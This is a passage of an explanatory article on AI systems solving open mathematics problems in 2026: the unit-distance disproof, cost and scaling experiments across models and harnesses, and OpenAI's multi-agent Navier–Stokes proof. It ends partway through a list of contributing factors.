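1. Take a field of degree 2f in which the prime 101 splits into f pairs of factors. Using powers of these factors up to k gives (k + 1)ᶠ combinations.
2. Some combinations do not correspond to an actual number in the field. Sort them into classes so that the ratio of any two in the same class does. The largest class contains at least the average number of combinations.
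3. Divide each of these ratios by its mirror image, the same number with i replaced by −i. The result always has size 1, so adding it to another number moves that number by exactly one unit.
4. Each number in the field corresponds to f points, one in each of f planes. Collect all the numbers with a certain denominator whose points lie within a fixed distance of a centre. The fields are chosen so that a unit step has length 1 in every plane, which keeps enough of the numbers inside this region.
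5. Keep only the points in the first plane. Different numbers still give different points, and the unit steps still join points one unit apart.

Both the number of points and the number of unit steps grow exponentially with f. For example, if each increase in f multiplied the points by 1,000 and the steps by 2, each of n points would have about n^0.1 neighbours, which would be enough to disprove the conjecture.

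The number of classes could cancel this gain if it grew too fast, so the proof needs infinitely many fields in which it grows slowly. Number theorists already had such fields from the 1960s, when Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed how to build infinite class field towers, which are sequences of fields that each contain the one before. Their test shows that a tower never ends if the group describing its symmetries has d generators and at most d²/4 relations (equations that the generators must satisfy). Alon and colleagues give an example with five generators and at most six relations, just under the limit of 6.25.

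In this example the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026) improved each step and reached an exponent of 1.014. If we ignore a constant factor, Sawin's theorem guarantees ten neighbours per point only when there are about 10⁷¹ points, while Erdős's grid gives most points 128 neighbours with only a hundred million points. The new construction is better than the grid only for enormous numbers of points, which are what the conjecture was about.

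Lijie Chen obtained the proof from OpenAI's model in a single attempt, and Mark Sellke and Sawhney, both at OpenAI, checked it. Daniel Litt, an outside mathematician who knows class field towers, then checked it for them. He and his eight coauthors on the companion paper also worked out their own version of the proof. As of 18 October, the year's most prominent AI results had not passed peer review at a journal, according to בליזובסקי (2026), in *בינה מלאכותית ובעיות המתמטיקה של ארדוש*.

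### Why mathematicians had missed it

Noga Alon believes that every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem, and Bloom had put it on a list of the top ten Erdős problems a month before the announcement. But most people were trying to prove the conjecture. Timothy Gowers had thought about it a little and never considered that it might be false.

Bloom writes that, to solve the problem, a mathematician would have needed to spend serious time on it, try to disprove it, persist with other number fields, and know enough about class field towers. Few people met even the first three conditions. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using number fields of limited degree. He thought of letting the degree grow, but such constructions are hard to keep track of and often fail.

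Sawin also points out that the improvement appears only when the number field grows while the primes and the size of the region stay fixed. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose one field and take more and more points from it. Every field then gives essentially the same result as the Gaussian integers, so there is no sign that a larger field would help. A search that kept only changes that improved the result would have stopped before finding the improvement.

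Arul Shankar read the model's recorded reasoning and found that most of it was about constructing a counterexample. The model moved quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics, then worked methodically on the right one. Its speed and persistence let it try unpromising ideas, but it also had to identify which one to pursue.

Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. An expert without a hint of k bits could try all 2ᵏ possible hints, so Gowers proposes 2ᵏ + t as a rough measure, where t is the time needed to finish the proof once the hint is known. Replacing 10 bits of hints would take about 1,000 tries, and replacing 60 bits would take about 10¹⁸. The tradeoff between speed and guidance is the same as in the 20-step search.

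Gowers thinks the hints for the unit-distance problem would be fairly short, perhaps to look for a counterexample, generalise Erdős's grid, and let the degree of the field grow while the primes stay small. He suspects an expert would need many more hints to find Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof about the number of different distances among n points, a related Erdős problem. If so, the model may have an advantage on problems where a few unlikely choices lead to a proof, but be unable to find proofs that need many surprising ideas. Gowers does not expect such a limit to last. He thinks AI will soon solve many problems that people cannot dismiss as easier than they looked.

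Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the experts who wrote the companion paper would have found the counterexample if they had spent a similar amount of time looking for one. She also says there was no particular reason for anyone to assemble them. On her account, the model's contribution was to work on the problem while mathematicians were working on other things. Nobody can test whether the experts would have found the counterexample, and Tsimerman warns that completed proofs always look more obvious than they were.

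Other models have since reached similar results. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system based on Gemini 3.1 Pro that arrived at the central structure of OpenAI's proof after 15 rounds of exploration, without internet access. The system carried partial results and failed attempts from each round into the next. The Decoder reports in *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem* that, according to Anthropic employees, several copies of the company's model Claude Mythos shared ideas and also solved the problem, often by a different route. Both attempts support Wood's view that the solution was within reach of existing knowledge. But the people who ran them already knew the conjecture was false, which is the first of Gowers's hints.

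### New results and the limits of the method

Within days mathematicians were using related techniques on other problems. Four of them, including Bloom, disproved a version of the sum-product conjecture, which says that a set of numbers cannot have both few different sums and few different products. For example, the numbers from 1 to 10 have 19 different sums of two numbers but 42 different products, while the first ten powers of 2 have 55 sums but 19 products. The four mathematicians found sets of real numbers for which both counts grow more slowly than the conjecture allows. The conjecture is still open for whole numbers.

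Tao published his own explanation of the unit-distance constructions on 3 July. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) continued Sawin's work on the exponent.

Sawin also tried to apply the method to Guth and Katz's problem on the number of different distances and to unit distances in three dimensions, and found serious obstacles in both. In Guth and Katz's problem, a prime p improves the result by a factor of only about 1 + 1/p, which is too little to offset the loss from using larger fields. In the unit-distance problem, the same prime at least doubles the number of choices.

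### Is it only recombination?

Every main ingredient of the proof had appeared before. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had built class field towers in which chosen primes split. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had sorted combinations of factors into classes in a similar way for another problem. People who see AI mathematics as recombination can therefore say that the model joined known results, as Swanson did, without inventing anything.

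Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a more general argument in *LLMs can't jump*. He accepts that language models can find patterns in examples and reason from given premises. But he argues that they lack the ability to jump from experience to new basic principles, as Einstein did when he developed general relativity.

The choice of problems may also make AI look more capable than it is. According to Quanta Magazine, most Erdős problems come from number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models have done best so far. They also range from easy to very hard, so a system can solve some before it can solve most. Bloom's list made it simple to try hundreds at once, and many had received little human attention. Litt says that people, by contrast, choose a few questions and try to understand them deeply. In his own field, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, he thinks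 well-known problems more often need a new theory than a clever argument. In May he reported that AI had made little difference there.

But much human mathematics also joins known methods. Mathematicians had already used class field towers to design error-correcting codes and to pack spheres in many dimensions, and nobody dismissed that work as mere recombination. Litt compares the unit-distance result with another example, Zeev Dvir's short proof of the finite field Kakeya conjecture. Gowers would have recommended the unit-distance paper for *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading mathematics journal, if a person had written it. Shankar thinks the paper shows that AI models can have original ideas and carry them through.

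The objection is stronger when it concerns credit. Wood says OpenAI's paper did not properly cite several closely related works. If a person had written it, readers would assume the author had found the ideas independently. But a language model has probably read the earlier papers, and Victor Wang thinks the model's recorded reasoning suggests it drew on the work of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna.

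Describing all these results as recombination also hides large differences in difficulty. GPT-5 only had to recognise that a published theorem answered problem 339. OpenAI's model had to pick one combination out of a vast number, reverse the usual roles of the primes and the field, and show that the parts fitted together. Its success is strong evidence against the claim that joining known results can settle only minor questions. It has little bearing on Zahavy's argument, because every Erdős problem is a precise question within accepted mathematics and does not require new basic principles.

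## The same open problems at different budgets and with different models

Announced solutions to Erdős problems don't show how much of the progress came from better models and how much from more attempts. Tao repeated in a 2026 lecture that failures go unannounced, and complained that outsiders often don't know what a result cost or how much mathematicians steered the model. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, adds that people don't systematically compare different models on the same problems. To separate the effects of speed and intelligence, an experiment has to test several models on the same problems with the same budget, then change the budget while keeping the model the same.

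### Trading search for training in Hex

The cleanest experiment of this kind used the board game Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones on hexagonal cells and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite sides. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Andy Jones (2021) trained AlphaZero players with different amounts of compute and let them search for different lengths of time before each move. A player with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the games, which is odds of 2 to 1. If every doubling of compute doubles the odds, a player with ten times the compute would win about 10 games out of 11.

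Jones also found that a player trained with ten times as much compute could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search. This holds until the player makes the move its network suggests for the current position, without looking ahead.

Suppose training takes 1,000 units of compute and search takes 150 units a game. Ten times the training takes another 9,000 units but cuts search to 10 units a game, so it saves compute overall after about 65 games. More search is therefore the better use of compute for someone who needs a single answer, and more training is better for a company whose model will work on thousands of problems. Jones had expected search to require much less compute than training. He suggests that search can substitute for training because a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

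He also warns that the smooth results could be special to Hex, which has very simple rules. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that playing strength grew with training compute in a similar way in Connect Four and Pentago. Open problems differ from all three games in that a solver that never completes a proof may get no sign of whether it is improving, while even a weak Hex player finishes every game and learns who won.

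### Sixty-eight open problems at $300 each

On 1 September 2026, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* reported a test on 68 unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom chose them from the 652 then open on his website, looking for ones whose solution would deserve a paper in a good journal. Each model got one attempt at each problem, with no internet access and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It had to write a Lean proof of the conjecture or of its negation.

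A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems. It found a counterexample to problem 74 in 15 hours for $218 and proved problem 126 in 16 hours for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts at the same problems, with larger budgets and some changes to the software around the model. Over all its attempts, Astra solved five problems:

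| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |

All the attempts cost over $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the first run. Counting failed attempts, the first two solutions therefore cost about $10,000 each, and the next three about $67,000 each. The 14 successful attempts in the table cost less than $5,400 in total. Most of the money went to 172 failed attempts at the other problems.

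Every successful attempt at the last three problems cost more than $300, so the original limit would have stopped them all early. Other attempts at the same problems failed, so a larger limit alone does not guarantee success. If the success rates in the table are typical, one attempt at each of the 68 problems with the larger budgets would solve about three.

Problems 74 and 126 give the best comparison between models. Astra solved them in all ten attempts for less than $300 each, while the other four models solved neither within the same limit. Some of Astra's later attempts used different software, so the model was not the only difference. But the choice of model clearly mattered more than luck on these two problems.

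The overall scores are much less informative. Two successes out of 68 are consistent with a true success rate from about 0.4 to 10 percent. A model with a 3 percent chance on each problem would score zero about 13 percent of the time, so the four zeros don't show that those models have no chance. The problems also aren't fully independent, since three of the 68 are different possible answers to one question about colouring the plane, and seven concern the same type of number set.

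If Astra fails at a problem three times, its chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 63 percent, at 95 percent confidence. By 29 October, other people and systems had solved 12 of the problems that Astra had not, many of them in OpenAI's October release, according to Epoch AI.

The Lean requirement may also hide some mathematical ability. OpenAI's proof about unit distances took 18 pages in ordinary language, but a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to prove a deep theorem that the paper could cite. A model that scores zero on this test can still help with other open problems. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous question about when a polynomial formula can be reversed. He said he had found it with Claude Fable 5.

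### A simple loop around different models

A larger set of comparisons comes from a group at Meta. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, describe a simple harness, which is the software that gives a model its tools and decides when it stops. It works as follows:

1. The model edits a Lean file. After each edit, Lean reports errors and lists what remains to be proved. The model can also search Lean's library of known theorems.
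2. When the model submits the file, or after a fixed number of turns, a separate program checks the proof against the original statement.
3. If the check fails, a language model summarises what worked and what went wrong, and the prover continues from the same file with this summary.
4. The loop ends when the check succeeds or the money runs out.

The longest successful attempts went through up to 1,123 summaries, 95 hours of work or 7,124 lines of proof.

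Since the harness stays the same, the results show the effect of changing the model:

| Test | Model | Solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 advanced algebra problems | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 43 | $14 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81 | $113 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90 | $38 |
| 23 graduate-level theorems | Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | $44 |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 13 | $49 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 14 | $26 |

The costs for the 23 theorems are averages over successes only. DeepSeek's score may be too low because the researchers mistakenly ran it without the summaries. Companies also charge different prices per token (a short piece of text that a model reads or writes), so dollars measure computation only roughly. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol solved more of the algebra problems than Gemini at a third of the cost, and spending more on Gemini would have widened that cost gap.

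Models can differ greatly on the same problem. Eleven attempts with Claude Opus 4.7, which took 255 hours and cost $6,000 in total, failed to prove a theorem in group theory that GPT-5.6 Sol proved in the same harness. Based on those failures alone, Opus 4.7's chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 24 percent, but the attempts were long, and running more to find out would have been expensive.

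Moalla and colleagues also ran their system on 236 statements listed as open, and GPT-5.6 Sol proved eight of them, or 3.4 percent. One concerns the smallest N for which every colouring of the numbers from 1 to N in red and blue includes k evenly spaced numbers of the same colour. The model proved that N grows faster than 2ᵏ as k increases. Another is about whether a certain quantum state of nine particles exists. Three came from the encyclopedia of number sequences, and two needed corrections to their formal statements first.

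The system exposed other mistakes by proving that the statements as written were false. For example, it quickly "disproved" a version of the Poincaré conjecture about four-dimensional shapes, because the person who translated it into Lean had left out a condition.

### One long attempt against several

A fixed budget can allow one long attempt or several short ones. In the formula for repeated attempts, only the number of attempts matters, because each one starts from scratch. A solver that keeps its partial results from one attempt to the next can do better.

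Moalla and colleagues tested this on six Erdős problems that AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system, had attempted. h1 and AlphaProof Nexus both used Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the five problems both could solve, one long h1 attempt succeeded 82.5 percent of the time and cost $121 on average when it succeeded. Three attempts with the simple version of AlphaProof Nexus succeeded 75.4 percent of the time, at $191. The full version, which adds several provers working in parallel and a system for rating partial proofs, succeeded 76 percent of the time at $317, excluding the cost of one component.

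These costs leave out failed searches. Within h1, where the researchers had complete records, one long attempt reached the 82.5 percent rate for $138, including failures, while three shorter attempts in parallel cost $202. But with a larger budget, repeated attempts reached higher success rates. On one problem, six attempts raised the rate to 94 percent for $535.

On the sixth problem, all 16 h1 attempts failed because Lean ran out of time, while the full version of AlphaProof Nexus succeeded in half of its attempts. The failures came from the software between the model and Lean, not necessarily from a missing idea. On average, h1 solved 69 percent of the six problems with one attempt at each, 80 percent with three, and 83 percent, or five of the six, with ten. More attempts could not raise this further, because h1's chance of solving the sixth problem was effectively zero.

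Spending more on each step can also reduce the total cost. Moalla and colleagues ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on 100 university competition problems. It solved 89 at $20.63 each when set to think briefly, and 99 at $5.34 each when set to think at length. With the extra thought, the same trained model made better choices and needed fewer steps, avoiding many failed attempts to run the proof through Lean.

### Finding a strategy and carrying it out

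*When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (Hasan, Jain and Samin, 2026) models when a long attempt is better. The model divides an attempt into equal blocks of computation and separates finding a workable strategy from turning it into a complete proof.

Let α be the chance of finding a strategy in any one block, if the solver does not have one yet. Let ε(m) be the chance of finishing the proof within m blocks, counting the block in which the solver found the strategy. The chance of a complete proof within K blocks is

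α ε(K) + α(1 − α) ε(K − 1) + … + α(1 − α)ᴷ⁻¹ ε(1)

The first term covers a strategy found in the first block, with K blocks to finish it, and the last term covers one found in the final block, with only one block to finish it. A fresh one-block attempt succeeds with probability q = α × ε(1), so a low q can mean that strategies are hard to find or take a long time to carry out.

Two hypothetical solvers each succeed in 10 percent of one-block attempts. Solver A finds a strategy 10 percent of the time and always finishes it in the same block. Solver B finds one 20 percent of the time, finishing half of these in the same block and the rest in the next.

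| | Eight separate one-block attempts | One eight-block attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Solver A | 57% | 57% |
| Solver B | 57% | 81% |

Solver B wastes half of its strategies when it has to restart after every block. Short tests alone can't distinguish it from solver A.

Hasan and colleagues prove that when strategies are very rare and extra time helps to finish them, a single long attempt is the best use of a budget. But if a solver can get stuck with a strategy that it will never finish, it is better to start again.

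Four models attempted 57 olympiad problems, with up to eight blocks of 200,000 tokens per attempt. To measure the second task separately, each model made three long attempts per problem, or 171 in total, with a sketch of a correct strategy in at most 25 words. GPT-5.5 completed 162 proofs in the first block and only six more in the next seven. For these problems, finding the strategy seems to have been almost the whole difficulty for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 113 in the first block and 153 by the eighth, so it often needed more time even with the strategy.

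The researchers then predicted how many unaided long attempts would succeed. The repeated-attempts formula worked well for GPT-5.5, with a typical error of 2.4 out of 171. For Opus the typical error was 7.2, which fell to 2.9 when the two tasks were separated. The formula was less accurate for Muse Spark 1.2, a Meta model. When four attempts shared the budget, it predicted about 79 successes, but there were 93. Another AI model graded most of the proofs, though a panel of olympiad medallists agreed with its verdict in 48 of 50 cases.

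Whether it is better to continue an unfinished attempt or restart also depends on the model. With Muse, always continuing lost about ten solutions on average at each decision compared with choosing the better option for each problem, while always restarting lost fewer than one. With Opus, continuing was the better rule.

This helps explain why long attempts did well in h1. After a model has found the main idea, writing thousands of lines of Lean still takes many steps, and a restart loses that work. Their success is weaker evidence about problems that need a strategy the model wouldn't try. For those, a 25-word sketch, like one of Gowers's hints, can help more than any amount of extra time.

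### How the cost grows with difficulty

Gowers also suggested, at a workshop in September 2025, that machines take each step faster than mathematicians but are worse at skipping hopeless paths. If so, machines should do better than mathematicians on easy problems and worse on hard ones, because the number of paths grows quickly with difficulty.

Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, tested a version of this idea. Project Euler is a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs. The researchers used 3,840 AI attempts at 50 puzzles and measured each puzzle's difficulty by the times of its five fastest human solvers. They then fitted the formula

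machine effort = a × (human time)ᵇ

where machine effort is the number of tokens generated per correct answer, including those in failed attempts. If b is greater than 1, the machine's effort grows faster than human time.

Contrary to the prediction, the exponent b was below 1 for 20 of the 25 model setups, including the strongest models. For GPT-5.4 it was 0.644, so a puzzle that took people ten times as long needed only about 4.4 times as many tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro needed 2.9 times as many. All five setups with b above 1 used extra software for planning or repeated attempts, and most of these results were very uncertain.

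But the calculation includes only puzzles that a model solved in at least half of its attempts, which leaves out the puzzles on which the model did worst. When Holmes and Schmitt lowered the requirement to a quarter of attempts, GPT-5.4's exponent rose to 0.752, and when they raised it to three quarters, the exponent fell to 0.510. Both values are below 1. They could not include puzzles that a model never solved, because the cost per correct answer would be infinite.

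They also found that GPT-5.4's chance of success halved for roughly every four additional hours that a puzzle took people. If this trend continued, a puzzle that took the best people 40 hours would need about 900 attempts per success. The number of attempts would double with every further four hours, so it would eventually grow faster than any fixed value of b allows. This is compatible with the earlier finding, which describes puzzles that the model usually solves, because this one includes puzzles that it usually doesn't. Few puzzles in the data took people longer than four hours, so the 40-hour figure is only an illustration.

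Holmes and Schmitt offer several possible reasons for the low exponents. Machines write code much faster than people, and hard puzzles may need more code. Suppose a person spends 30 minutes on the mathematics and two hours programming, while a model spends 45 minutes on the mathematics and 15 minutes programming. The model finishes in less than half the time, although it is slower at the mathematics. Models may also waste tokens on easy puzzles by checking their answers too often, which makes effort appear to grow less as puzzles get harder. Research problems can require new concepts, and puzzles that people solve in a few hours with known methods don't test whether a model can develop them.

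Newer models increased the length of tasks AI could complete faster than repeated attempts could have. The best model in March 2025 succeeded half the time on tasks that take humans about 5 minutes, and by March 2026 that had grown to 4.3 hours.

### Does it help to know that a solution exists?

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published AI results on ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, including several posed by Erdős. The tokens in the successful attempts reportedly cost roughly $2,000. This figure is a poor guide to the total cost of making the discoveries because it excludes failed attempts. In Epoch's first run, Astra's two successful attempts cost $465, while the whole run cost about 43 times as much. OpenAI's ratio of total cost to the cost of successful attempts could be much higher or lower.

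Older models reportedly later proved one of the ten results too. One explanation is that they could always have done so but nobody had given them enough attempts. Another is that the people running them now knew the problem was within reach. The later solutions to the unit-distance problem raised a similar doubt.

Knowing whether a conjecture is true saves at most half of the work for a solver that would otherwise split its time equally between proving and disproving it. Knowing which problems are solvable can save far more. If Epoch had known which five problems Astra could solve, it could have skipped 172 failed attempts at the others, though the five proofs would have been no easier to find.

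Believing that a problem is solvable can also make a solver more persistent. The instructions in h1 told the model not to give up just because a problem is open, and they banned the words "impossible" and "too hard" as descriptions of the problem in the summaries. On the six Erdős problems, a single attempt with these instructions did better than six attempts with one-line instructions, with the same $150 limit per attempt. The longer instructions also explained the tools and the rules for a valid proof, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from encouragement. They also told the model writing the summaries that every theorem was meant to be proved, which may have hinted that a proof existed.

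A fairer test would give older models a mix of recently solved and still open problems without saying which were which. Epoch's list would now allow this. As of 29 October, none of the models Epoch had tested had a published training cutoff later than June 2026, when no one had yet solved a problem on the list.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. Chess programs followed this pattern. Moalla and colleagues designed h1 to test the idea on theorem proving, where many teams had built elaborate systems that prescribe how a model plans a proof and divides it into parts.

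Their results mostly support Sutton. Goedel-Architect, which splits a theorem into smaller ones and gives them to separate agents, solved 597 of 672 competition problems with its best of four attempts, at $1.47 per problem. h1 solved 598 with one attempt each, at $1.08, and both systems relied mainly on the same DeepSeek model. One team built a special procedure with a $1,000 budget for the hardest problem of a 2025 competition, but GPT-5.2 solved that problem in h1 for $81.52. Epoch also found no benefit on an earlier set of open problems from giving models extra planning tools or a library of papers.

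With the same Gemini 3 Flash model and the same $20 limit, however, h1 solved 69 of 100 problems, while an even simpler loop called AxProverBase solved 18. AxProverBase rewrote the whole proof after each error, and 42 percent of its failed checks stopped at a reference to a library file that did not exist. People designed the tools that prevented this in h1. Holmes and Schmitt also found that extra software let some older models solve a much wider range of puzzles, though they could not compare the setups under equal conditions.

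Sutton's argument is consistent with both results if helping a model act is different from telling it how to think. h1's designers chose how the model edits files and receives errors, but left the mathematics to the model. However, Moalla and colleagues were testing their own system, and many of their comparisons rest on a single run.

The comparisons between models are weaker evidence for the lesson than they seem. A newer model in an unchanged harness usually did better, and Moalla and colleagues attribute this to more training compute. But the companies also changed their training data and methods, and they publish too little to separate these causes. Jones could separate them in Hex because he trained every player himself.

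The lesson is also about which methods work best over the years, as computation gets cheaper. It doesn't imply that more inference compute will solve a particular problem with today's model. For example, eleven Opus 4.7 attempts failed to prove the group theory theorem, even with $6,000 of extra computation. MerLean, a system that follows a human-designed procedure for dividing proofs into parts, proved it with the same model in 3 hours and 12 minutes, using a plan with 32 parts. GPT-5.6 Sol then proved the theorem without that procedure.

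## One OpenAI model, two scales of effort: Navier–Stokes and 372 other results

In September and October 2026, OpenAI published results from an unreleased model that it had used at two very different scales. About 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids, and reached a proof within 88 hours. For most of the 372 groups of results that followed on 6 October, OpenAI says it gave one prompt to one agent. Comparing the two is much less controlled than the experiments with Hex or h1, because the problems and instructions also differed and OpenAI was still training the model during the Navier–Stokes run.

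### Four versions of the problem

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law of motion to a fluid. For a fluid of constant density, they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇ · u = 0

The unknown u is the velocity at each point and time. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. Its first term is how fast the velocity changes at a fixed point, and its second accounts for the piece moving to places where the velocity is different. The right side adds the push from differences in the pressure p, the friction inside the fluid, and any outside force f. The viscosity ν is high for honey and low for water. The last condition means that as much fluid flows into any region as flows out.

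The open question was whether a flow that starts smooth can reach infinite speed somewhere within a finite time. Mathematicians call such an event a singularity, or blow-up. A flow is smooth if its velocity has a rate of change, that rate has its own rate of change, and so on without end. Viscosity works against a blow-up by evening out differences in speed. Real fluids consist of molecules and never reach infinite speed, so a blow-up would show where the equations stop describing them.

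In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The official description, by the mathematician Charles Fefferman, contains four statements, and a proof of any one of them would settle the problem:

| Statement | Space | Outside force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | unlimited | none | every smooth start stays smooth |
| B | a repeating box | none | every smooth start stays smooth |
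| C | unlimited | smooth | some start and force lead to a breakdown |
| D | a repeating box | smooth | some start and force lead to a breakdown |

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of statements C and D on 8 September. In the solution, the fluid starts at rest, a smooth force sets it moving, and its total energy stays finite. A and C could both be true, because A covers only fluids with no outside force. The proof therefore leaves open whether a viscous fluid can blow up on its own.

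### Making enormous terms cancel

The problem would be easy if the force f were allowed to become infinite. We could choose any motion whose speed becomes infinite, put it into the equation, and call whatever is left over f. The motion would then solve the equation by definition. But f would normally become infinite too, which the rules do not allow.

A simple vortex shows how precise the cancellation has to be. Suppose its speed is proportional to 1 divided by its width, and the time left before the blow-up is proportional to the width squared. Relative to their starting values, the quantities change as follows:

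| Width | Time left | Speed | Energy in the vortex | Acceleration and friction terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.01 | 1,000,000 |

The energy shrinks even as the speed grows, because the fast region occupies less and less space, so finite energy alone cannot prevent a blow-up. But at a width of 0.01, the terms are a million times their original size, and they have to cancel to about one part in a million for the force to stay as small as it was at the start.

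Smoothness is an even stricter requirement. If the leftover force varies across a vortex of width 0.01, each further rate of change is about 100 times larger than the one before. For all of them to stay finite as the vortex narrows, the leftover force has to shrink faster than any power of the width. OpenAI's vortex also stretches into a long, thin shape as it spirals inward, so the numbers differ, but the proof needed the same kind of cancellation.

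### An infinite cascade of layers

Before 2026, most work on blow-ups relied heavily on computers. In 2013 Thomas Hou and Guo Luo simulated a fluid in a cylinder whose top and bottom halves spin in opposite directions. They used the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, and found strong signs of a blow-up. Jiajie Chen and Hou later proved that the blow-up occurs, combining mathematical estimates with computer calculations that kept track of every possible error. But the cylinder's wall helps cause the blow-up, and the prize problem has no walls.

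Luis Martínez-Zoroa took a different approach in his 2021 doctoral dissertation and developed it with his adviser, Diego Córdoba. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes their method, which did not use computers. They build a solution from infinitely many layers of motion, each free of singularities. Each layer has finer detail than the ones before it and gets its strength from them. If each layer takes half as long to grow as the one before, infinitely many fit into a finite time.

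The difficulty is that the combined force can be rough even if the force for each layer is smooth. In a simplified example, suppose a layer with N ripples per unit of length needs a force of size N^(−1.5). When N is a million, the force is a billionth and its slope is about N times larger, or a thousandth. Both shrink as N grows. But the slope's rate of change is about 1,000 and grows with N, so the combined force has a first derivative but no second one.

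This is close to what Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had achieved for the Euler equations by 2023. According to *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026), their force had slightly less than one and a half derivatives. With Fan Zheng, they extended the method to a version of Navier–Stokes with friction much weaker than real viscosity. They still needed corrections to make the combined force smooth, and a way to handle full viscosity.

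Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, made the force smooth for the Euler equations. They used several AI models, including some from OpenAI, and had a proof checked in Lean by 22 August 2026. Buckmaster said progress had been slow for most of the previous year.

### From the Euler equations to Navier–Stokes

OpenAI began training its new model on 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems, and they decided to try the model on all the open ones. The run went roughly as follows:

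1. OpenAI divided the agents into groups whose members could send one another messages. They could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups got statements A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem, and others got C and D.
2. It also set some easier problems, including whether the Euler equations can blow up without any outside force. Nearly 100 agents worked together for about 50 hours and produced a proof that they can.
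3. The researchers decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising problem. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler proof.
4. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.
5. During the run, they replaced the model with a version that had received more training.
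6. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first launch, a group of about 10,000 agents finished the proof. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it.

If the Euler group started at the same time as the others, the agents had only about 38 hours left for Navier–Stokes after that group finished. The 88 hours also don't include the years of work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

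### Thirteen million tokens per agent

OpenAI says the agents sent 2.7 million messages and generated about 130 billion tokens while solving Navier–Stokes. Across 10,000 agents, that averages 270 messages and about 13 million tokens each, or about 41 tokens per second per agent over 88 hours.

These averages are rough. "On the order of 10,000" could mean 5,000 agents or 20,000, which would give 26 million or 6.5 million tokens each. That figure also counts only the agents running at one time in the successful group, so the total may have been higher if OpenAI replaced some of them. The token count may include groups that worked on other versions of the problem. Many agents joined partway through, and some probably did far more than others. The average is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning the proof required.

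Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours would put in 880,000 hours of work, or about 100 years. But the group could not follow one line of thought for 100 years, because any sequence of dependent steps still had to fit into 88 hours.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens, the total for all the problems OpenAI tried, would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At the same price, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. Some reports mistakenly give the $15 million total as the cost of the Navier–Stokes proof alone. The $15 million and $6.5 million figures are estimates, because OpenAI used a different model and has not published what it costs to run.

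The Euler proof probably cost far less than the work on Navier–Stokes. Nearly 100 agents worked for 50 hours, or about 5,000 agent-hours, which is less than 1 percent of the maximum for Navier–Stokes. At 41 tokens a second, they would have generated about 740 million tokens, costing about $37,000 at Astra's price. This is only an estimate, but it suggests that a fairly small group of agents made the advance that led OpenAI to commit a larger group to Navier–Stokes.

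### What changed at the same time

A faster search cannot be the whole explanation for the Navier–Stokes result, because at least six things differed from earlier attempts:

- OpenAI considered the model significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and improved it again during the run.
- Thousands of agents worked at once.
- The agents could build on one another's partial results.
- People chose which problems to pursue, supplied the Euler proof, and passed ideas between groups.
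- The rumour persuaded OpenAI to spend far more on these problems than it otherwise might have.
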